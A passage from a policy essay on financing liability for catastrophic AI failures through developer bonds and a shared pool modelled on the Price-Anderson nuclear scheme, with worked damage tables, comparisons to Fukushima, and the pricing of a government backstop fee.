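If A grew from 40 to 50 points, it would need another $5 billion for its bond and would owe the pool up to $6 billion more. If F grew by 10 points, it would owe the pool up to $2.8 billion more. For the same growth, the pool therefore gives the leader more than twice as strong a disincentive as the smallest developer.

How much the pool pays after a disaster depends on whether the developers have paid into it in advance. The next table assumes that a developer whose model fails goes bankrupt after losing its bond, and so can't contribute afterwards.

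| What happens | Damage | From the failed developers' own bonds | From the pool if it collects afterwards | Left over | From a pool paid in advance | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D's model fails | $30 billion | $5 billion | $25 billion | Nothing | $25 billion | Nothing |
| A's model fails | $125 billion | $20 billion | $17 billion | $88 billion | $35 billion | $70 billion |
| All six fail together | $125 billion | $50 billion | Nothing | $75 billion | $35 billion | $40 billion |

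If D fails, the pool compensates victims in full, but A pays $13.6 billion for a disaster it did not cause, and careful companies would complain about this unfairness. If the pool followed Price-Anderson and collected only 15 percent of the maximum each year, victims would also have to wait for their money unless a bank or the government lent it to the pool.

The pool is much weaker when A fails, because A was supposed to supply more than half of it. The rising rate makes this worse. At a flat rate, the other five would owe $21 billion instead of $17 billion, and the pool would leave $84 billion of losses uncovered instead of $88 billion. The nuclear pool is less fragile because its largest member supplies only about 22 percent. A regulator that wanted a steeper charge on the biggest developers would do better to add it to their own bonds, which pay out when they fail, or to collect the pool's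 money in advance. Collecting it in advance would cost the six developers a combined $1.75 billion to $3.5 billion a year, at the annual cost of 5 to 10 percentage points used earlier for locked-up money.

### What the state still pays

Each version of the pool would leave victims or taxpayers to bear tens of billions of dollars in losses after a disaster on the scale of Hurricane Katrina. All the bonds and the whole pool together would cover about half of one percent of a loss as large as the coronavirus pandemic's.

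The nuclear scheme has the same gap. Damage to the public from Fukushima has exceeded $90 billion, and the Japanese government had to intervene. The Congressional Research Service calculates that if three reactors failed at one American site, the limit would be $47.8 billion, because every owner would owe its second-layer payment three times. Constellation's share would be about $10.5 billion. If the damage matched Fukushima's, at least $42 billion would remain, and Congress would have to decide who paid it. Constellation warns investors that Congress could raise the money from the nuclear industry.

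Critics of Price-Anderson call the limit an unjustified subsidy, since reactor owners never face the full cost of the worst accidents. Defenders answer that victims get a reliable source of payment, perhaps faster than through ordinary lawsuits. Both points would apply to AI. A legal limit would put a developer in the position of Shavell's utility, but developers are already in that position because their assets are limited. If a bond and a pool backed the legal limit, it would be far higher than what OpenAI, for example, could pay today.

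Trout argues that the government carries this risk even if it does not admit it, because no promise to withhold relief would be credible. It could at least charge for the protection. Nuclear owners have paid the government modest fees for its part in their scheme, and the government could divide a similar fee among AI developers according to a footprint score. Charging the largest developer a steep rate would do no harm here, since the government could still pay after that developer failed.

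The fee would be hard to set. Suppose the state covered the $70 billion left over after A's failure. If such a failure were expected once in 400 years, the fair fee would be $175 million a year. If it were expected once in 20,000 years, the fee would be $3.5 million. Insurers and the government once gave these two estimates for a serious reactor accident, and nuclear engineers knew far more about how reactors fail than anyone knows about mass failures of AI agents. Even the higher fee would be small for companies with tens of billions of dollars in revenue. AI developers now pay nothing for whatever relief the government would provide.
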